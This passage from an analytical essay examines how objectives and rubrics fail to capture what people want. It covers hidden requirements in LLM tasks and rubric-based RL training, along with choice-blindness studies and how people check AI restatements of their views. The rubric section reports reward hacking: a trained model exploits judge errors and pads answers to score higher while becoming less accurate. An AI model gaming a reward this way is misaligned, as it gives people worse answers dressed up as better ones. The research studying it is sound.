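Using a simple measure isn't always capture. Someone can count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel healthier, and drop the tracker if they don't. Nguyen also describes a harder-to-notice form, *application capture*, in which people still describe their values as before but judge success by the metric. The father might still say he wants a teacher to follow his daughter's conversations, yet feel satisfied whenever the school's app reports "96% of messages opened".

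This would undermine most of the faithfulness tests described earlier. He would endorse the measure, and it would predict his choices, because his choices had moved toward it. The loss might be visible only in what he wrote before the app existed.

### Can language models fill in what is missing?

These arguments mostly concern systems that have no information beyond their formula. A 2026 language model has been trained on a huge amount of text about what people want, so it doesn't need a special method to infer that a robot should avoid lava. It can probably also infer why the father mentioned a teacher. Perhaps people can leave things out of an objective as safely as they do in conversation.

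*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models often met requirements the prompt didn't mention. But they did so inconsistently, and this behavior was more likely to get worse when the developer updated the model. Writing every requirement into the prompt didn't solve the problem, because long lists of instructions lowered performance.

Models do less well when the missing requirement is harder to guess:

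- Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 simple-looking requests with unstated constraints, such as someone's privacy, that an agent could discover by looking around. The best model handled 48.3% of them correctly.
- In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the shopper's request, but only about 70% of those it had to get from the shopper's profile or by asking. Seven models' average accuracy fell from 51.8% to 27.2% as the number of requirements that the request only implied rose from at most one to three or more. Adding explicit requirements had no such effect.

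The researchers chose these cases because each had a hidden requirement, so failures on everyday requests are presumably rarer, and the newest models may do better. But if a request has three hidden requirements and an agent has an independent 70% chance of catching each, it will catch all three only 34% of the time.

### Training a model on a rubric

A model may understand what people want and still learn to do something else. In rubric training, a model writes answers, a second model judges which criteria each answer meets, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. They then used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the results.

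Some of the gains came from exploiting the judge's errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly earned medical points that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion with several parts. For example, a plan with tutors but no teacher might get credit for "tutors, with a teacher reading the chats".

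A better judge didn't solve the larger problem. The strong models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding something. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the imbalance in the rubrics explains the result.

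*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to how the points are combined. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured both the rubric score and "appropriateness", which was based on separate criteria written by doctors and not used in training. A language model judged both.

| What the training rewarded | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
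| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the model trained on the sum was told "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care. Points for minor advice had made up for the missing decision, just as extra lessons made up for unread chats in the timetable.

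In an experiment on the untrained model's answers, deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than a harmless rewording changed it. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up the points caused part of the damage. But the best version in the table still leaves about 60% of the loss, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may also be partly right. The groups' scores are also still added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

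Optimizing gently might not have helped much. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps, and then to 23.8. In the timetable example, by contrast, the first few hours did almost no damage. A penalty for straying from the original model prevented the drop only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

The same method improved creative and other writing, so the damage isn't universal. Two judges that saw no rubric also found this writing better. The models tested were small, and other models judged their output in both projects, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems or to human readers.

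Still, the reply is partly right. Strong models could recognize the worse answers without a rubric, so they evidently understood things the criteria left out, but the reward made little use of that understanding. Asking the judge for one overall score, which gives it more room to use its own judgment of a good answer, recovered nearly 40% of the loss.

Other researchers try to repair the rubrics. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), rubric writers first state in their own words what the user wants and why, because a rubric that takes "improve my Spanish" literally would reward beginners' word lists. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores randomly selected criteria at each step, so that the list the model trains on keeps changing. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors, which resembles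 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's regular updates, but it preserves the original rubric's purpose.

None of this is likely to restore a condition that disappeared before anyone wrote the rubric, like the "unless there is overwhelming evidence" left out of CoVal's short lists. To restore it, somebody has to compare the rubric with what people originally said. The deletion experiment is a simple way to do this, and a school district could copy it by taking a plan the father would accept, removing the teacher who reads the chats, and scoring the plan again. Under the rubric in the first section, the plan would lose 2 points out of 20, and a few small improvements elsewhere could offset that loss.

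## Do people notice when they have been restated wrongly?

The obvious people to ask whether a rubric matches the original comments are those who wrote them. The district could send the father its restatement and ask whether it is right. People could edit their values cards in much this way, though OpenAI never showed its final proposals to the participants. Asking people works only if they notice mistakes and mention them. Psychologists have run a more extreme test of whether people notice, by secretly changing their answers and handing them back. They call the failure to notice *choice blindness*.

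### Answers that changed on the page

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people in a Swedish park for *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. Each rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated statements on current issues, such as whether the government should be free to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

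The form was on a clipboard, and some of its statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

The researchers then had each person read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed. To rule out misunderstandings, they summed up each answer in a question that began "So you do agree that". People noticed about 41% of the reversals on the spot, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. At least once, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough that three independent raters all agreed they had done so.

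Indifference to the questions doesn't seem to fully explain why these people missed reversals. The reversals they missed had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and they missed 31% of reversals even when their original answer was a 1 or a 9. They caught more when their original answer was more extreme, but people who described their moral opinions as strong in general did no better than others.

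In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) repeated the trick during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. They asked 113 voters about 12 campaign issues, then changed enough of each voter's answers to put that voter on the other side. Voters corrected 22% of the changed answers they discussed. The researchers then added up the answers in front of each voter, and 92% of voters accepted a total that placed them in the opposing camp.

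Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, did the same with 56 people before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, and with thousands more online. The online participants were asked directly whether they wanted to change the answer on the screen, yet they left 55% of 4,848 altered answers as they were. These alterations were milder, since the software moved each answer only just past the midpoint. People also reported less confidence in the altered answers, even those they left alone, so they may have sensed the change to some degree.

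In the most recent experiment, *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people pick the better of two AI answers, a standard task in training language models. After four of the 20 choices, participants saw the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify it. One participant picked an explanation that connected the name "morning star" with Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

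| Experiment | What people had judged | Changes they caught at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, park | Moral views | 41% |
| Sweden, 2010 election | Political issues | 22% |
| Argentina, 2015, in person | Political issues | 40% |
| Argentina, 2015, online | Political issues | 45% |
| Online, 2026 | Unfamiliar AI answers | 9% |

The researchers used different criteria for whether someone had noticed a wrong restatement, so small differences between the rows mean little. The low figure in the last row is probably due in part to the material, because few people have a settled view about which of two chatbot answers is better.

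### Noticing without saying so

Some of these people may have noticed and kept quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs, and eight times showed them the one they had turned down. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Later, when they looked through all the pairs, they identified 84% of the swaps.

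Ten of the 41 participants never objected to a swapped photo, yet they picked out the swaps afterwards about as well as the others did. Nine of those ten said they thought the wrong photos were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said they made up reasons for choosing a photo they hadn't chosen. Pupils often widen in surprise, and participants' pupils widened more after swaps they didn't report than after ordinary trials.

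The later task may overstate how much people noticed, because by then they knew about the swaps and could guess some of them from their own taste in photographs. But 30 of the 41 had mentioned the changes before the researchers explained anything. A photograph is easier to recognize than a sentence, so these results don't show that the Swedish voters secretly noticed too.

A mistake stays in the father's profile whether he misses it or notices it and says nothing, but the two cases need different remedies. If people don't notice mistakes, they need an easier way to compare the two texts. If they notice but say nothing, they need to hear that mistakes are likely and that the district wants to know about them. Many of the people who let some swaps pass told Grassi and colleagues that they thought they had pressed the wrong key. The Swedish participants who caught a reversal also tended to blame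 themselves, for misreading the question or marking the wrong end of the scale.

### What carries over to AI restatements

None of these experiments altered a sentence the person had written. The father would probably recognize a reversal of his own comment sooner than someone who had circled 12 numbers on a form. People also don't expect the print on a form to change, but most know that an AI can make mistakes. For both reasons, people may notice mistakes in an AI's restatement more often than participants noticed the changes in these experiments.

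On the other hand, the political and moral experiments reversed people's views, and the in-person ones made people explain the result aloud. An AI more often drops a condition, and its user may only skim the text. "You are open to AI tutors in your daughter's school" leaves out the father's condition, "only if a teacher reads what they tell her," without reversing his view, and nothing on the screen marks the omission.

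So the percentages in the table can't tell us how many mistakes people would catch in their AI profiles. They are still a good reason not to treat an approval rate as an accuracy rate. If a share *e* of restatements is wrong, people catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, and nobody objects to a right one, then

$$\text{approval}=1-c\,e$$

Suppose people notice 45% of wrong restatements (*c* = 45%) and approve all other restatements. A system that is wrong about one person in ten then gets 95.5% approval, and a system that is wrong about one in four gets about 89%. That is the same as the share of people who felt well represented after making their values cards. Nothing suggests that a quarter of those cards were wrong, but the approval rate alone can't rule it out.

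Later tests may not reveal the mistakes either. Wu trained small models to score answers after deliberately swapping some of the human preferences they learned from. With 10% swapped, one model's accuracy on the usual test fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With about 16% swapped, the margin by which it favored the better answers had halved. (Real annotation platforms don't swap people's choices, so the 91% that Wu's participants missed says nothing about how many labels in real training data are wrong.)

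### When approval means persuasion

The father might also approve a wrong restatement because reading it changed his mind. In the Swedish election experiment, Hall and colleagues asked people how they meant to vote, both before and after the trick, by marking a 100-millimeter line between the two coalitions. People with altered answers moved an average of 16 millimeters toward the false result, compared with less than 2 in a control group. Ten percent switched sides and another 19% went from a side to undecided. (The paper's headline figure, that 48% were willing to consider a switch, also includes people who were undecided at the start.)

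The Argentine experiments found no such effect. None of the in-person participants who favored one candidate switched to the other. Online, 5% changed their voting intention, against 3.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people in the United States see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for the moment.

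A false account of someone's views can therefore shift them, but not reliably. Party loyalty seems to protect people from this. Argentine participants often explained that they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, and about half of the Swedes who didn't shift cited their ideology or how they had voted before. Few parents feel a comparable loyalty about who should read a tutor's transcripts, so their views might be easier to shift, though nobody has tested that.

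AI writing help can shift people's opinions without any trickery. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote with a GPT-3 assistant that favored one side of a question moved toward that side in both their writing and their opinions. The more recent chatbot experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* also found shifts, but they were temporary.

The order of the questions therefore matters. Suppose the father rejects the second AI reader on Monday, reads in his profile on Tuesday that he is "open to AI in education", and accepts the second reader on Wednesday. The profile looks accurate if the district checks it against his Wednesday answer, but wrong if it uses Monday's. He is free to change his mind, and perhaps the district should act on his later answer. But that answer can't show that the profile captured what he meant when he wrote the comment. To test that, the district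 has to collect his judgments before he sees the profile.

### Eight of 91 users

On Habermolt, AI agents write opinions that their users can edit. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised one.

The site tries to get people to look by sending a weekly email about one of the agent's recent actions, which a language model picks as the most likely to misrepresent the user. But the model compares the action only with the agent's notes, so it can't detect when an opinion repeats a mistake in the notes.

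The other 83 may have stayed silent because their opinions were accurate or because they never read them. The corrections show that at least some opinions needed work. In 12 exchanges, roughly half prompted by a special email about risky cases, users told their agents what was wrong. One wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying." Some toned down a claim, for example from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure", and others added a side of the issue that the agent had left out.

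Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with a new version, and in two of those the user had inserted text by hand. One of the other three began when the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favor of world government, and the user gave up.

Corrections mostly change the agent's notes, and therefore its future opinions, but not the opinions it has already posted in other discussions. A user whose agent has repeated a mistake in 20 discussions has to find and fix each one. Low and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse the more the agent does.

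They also note that the site can't tell whether a user is correcting the agent's mistake or has changed their mind, and suggest asking. Asking seems worthwhile, although people who blame themselves for a researcher's trick may also blame themselves for an agent's mistake.

A district could test whether parents' silence means that their comments were restated correctly. It could pay a random sample of parents to check several restatements of their own comments, including one with a deliberate mistake, and tell them about the mistake afterwards. If parents caught half of the planted mistakes and correctly objected to 5% of the other restatements, the district could estimate that about 10% of the others were wrong, assuming parents catch real mistakes at the same rate. The estimate would be too low if real mistakes were harder to spot.

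### Showing people the source

The simplest aid is to print the father's comment directly above the restatement. Wu's tests of 15 language models hint at how much this might help. Wu had each model choose between two answers, then calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. When the model's original explanation was still in the conversation, nine of the 15 accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. When the conversation contained only the letter of the chosen answer, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still rejected nearly every false claim. Wu did not test whether people would also do better when they can see their original choice.

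People find it harder to notice a wrong restatement when the text describes a whole group. Zaghouani proposes linking every clause of a group statement to the comments that probably shaped it. Software would look for comments with similar wording, and rewrite the clause without a particular comment to see whether anything changed. Participants could look up what their own comment had influenced, and could challenge three clauses per round, or more if they belonged to an underrepresented group.

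This is a design for others to test, and both ways of finding the links can fail. Similarity scores can match a sentence with its reversal, as Frias found. And if 20 parents made the same point, removing any one of their comments might change nothing, so each parent would seem to have had no influence. The links also start from the statement, so the father can't click on a condition it leaves out. He could still learn that his comment had influenced nothing, which would at least alert him.

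Mahajan's coverage scores don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake, so officials could use them to decide whom to phone.

### Trust without a test

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a system that shows people how it represents them, and tested it with 181 Americans. About half first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and three policies, including a $30 minimum wage. GPT-4.1 used the transcripts to predict how strongly each person would support each policy.

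About half of the participants, only some of whom had been interviewed, then explored a display of other people's predicted positions, with recordings and excerpts from those people's interviews. Participants who had been interviewed could also see their own predicted position and excerpts, and could press a button to disagree with the prediction.

Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them. Among people who had not done an interview, and whose views the system had therefore never tried to restate, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect. Among those who had done one, it raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people felt more invested and so took the loss harder.

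The researchers also fixed the outcomes of the decisions in advance, because they wanted to study how people react to losing, and chose sets of profiles whose average position matched. One participant said they had suspected that the vote percentages weren't real, but were reassured by hearing their own recording. The recordings were real, but the researchers had arranged the balance of opinion shown on the screen.

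People can evidently come to trust a system more without any test of whether it represents them correctly. The predictions matched people's votes 82% of the time, so nearly one in five was wrong. This isn't a flaw in the experiment, which was about legitimacy. But a district that adopted such a system and measured only trust wouldn't learn whether it had represented parents correctly. It would learn more from the share of wrong predictions that people corrected with the button.

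### Asking for criticism, or for a decision

There is better evidence for written critique than for source links. In the controlled test of the Habermas Machine, people ranked group statements higher when the machine had used their critiques. Everyone in that test had to write a critique, whereas people on Habermolt had to choose to complain, and hardly anyone did. The comparison is rough because the two groups had quite different reasons for taking part. Still, asking every parent "What did we get wrong or leave out?" would probably draw more corrections than an "edit" button, especially from people who notice a mistake but assume it is their own.

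Unlike a critique, a question about a concrete case doesn't depend on the father spotting what is missing. The district could ask him, "Would you accept the tutors if a contractor audited them once a year and no teacher read the chats?" If he says no and his profile implies yes, the district has found a mistake, even if he never reads the profile. Questions of this kind led the man who had written a rule about email addresses to accept an address that his rule would have excluded.

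Concrete language seems to help less when people only have to approve a text. In the Swedish park, people immediately caught 49% of the reversals in statements about current issues and 34% of those in statements about general principles. But when Hall and colleagues included reversals that people reported afterwards, the rates were 50% and 44%, which was not a reliable difference.

Someone also has to think of the right case. A language model could compare the father's comment with his profile, look for plans on which the two seem to imply different answers, and ask him about three or four of them before he sees the profile. Preferably, this would not be the model that wrote the profile, because that model might overlook the same condition again.
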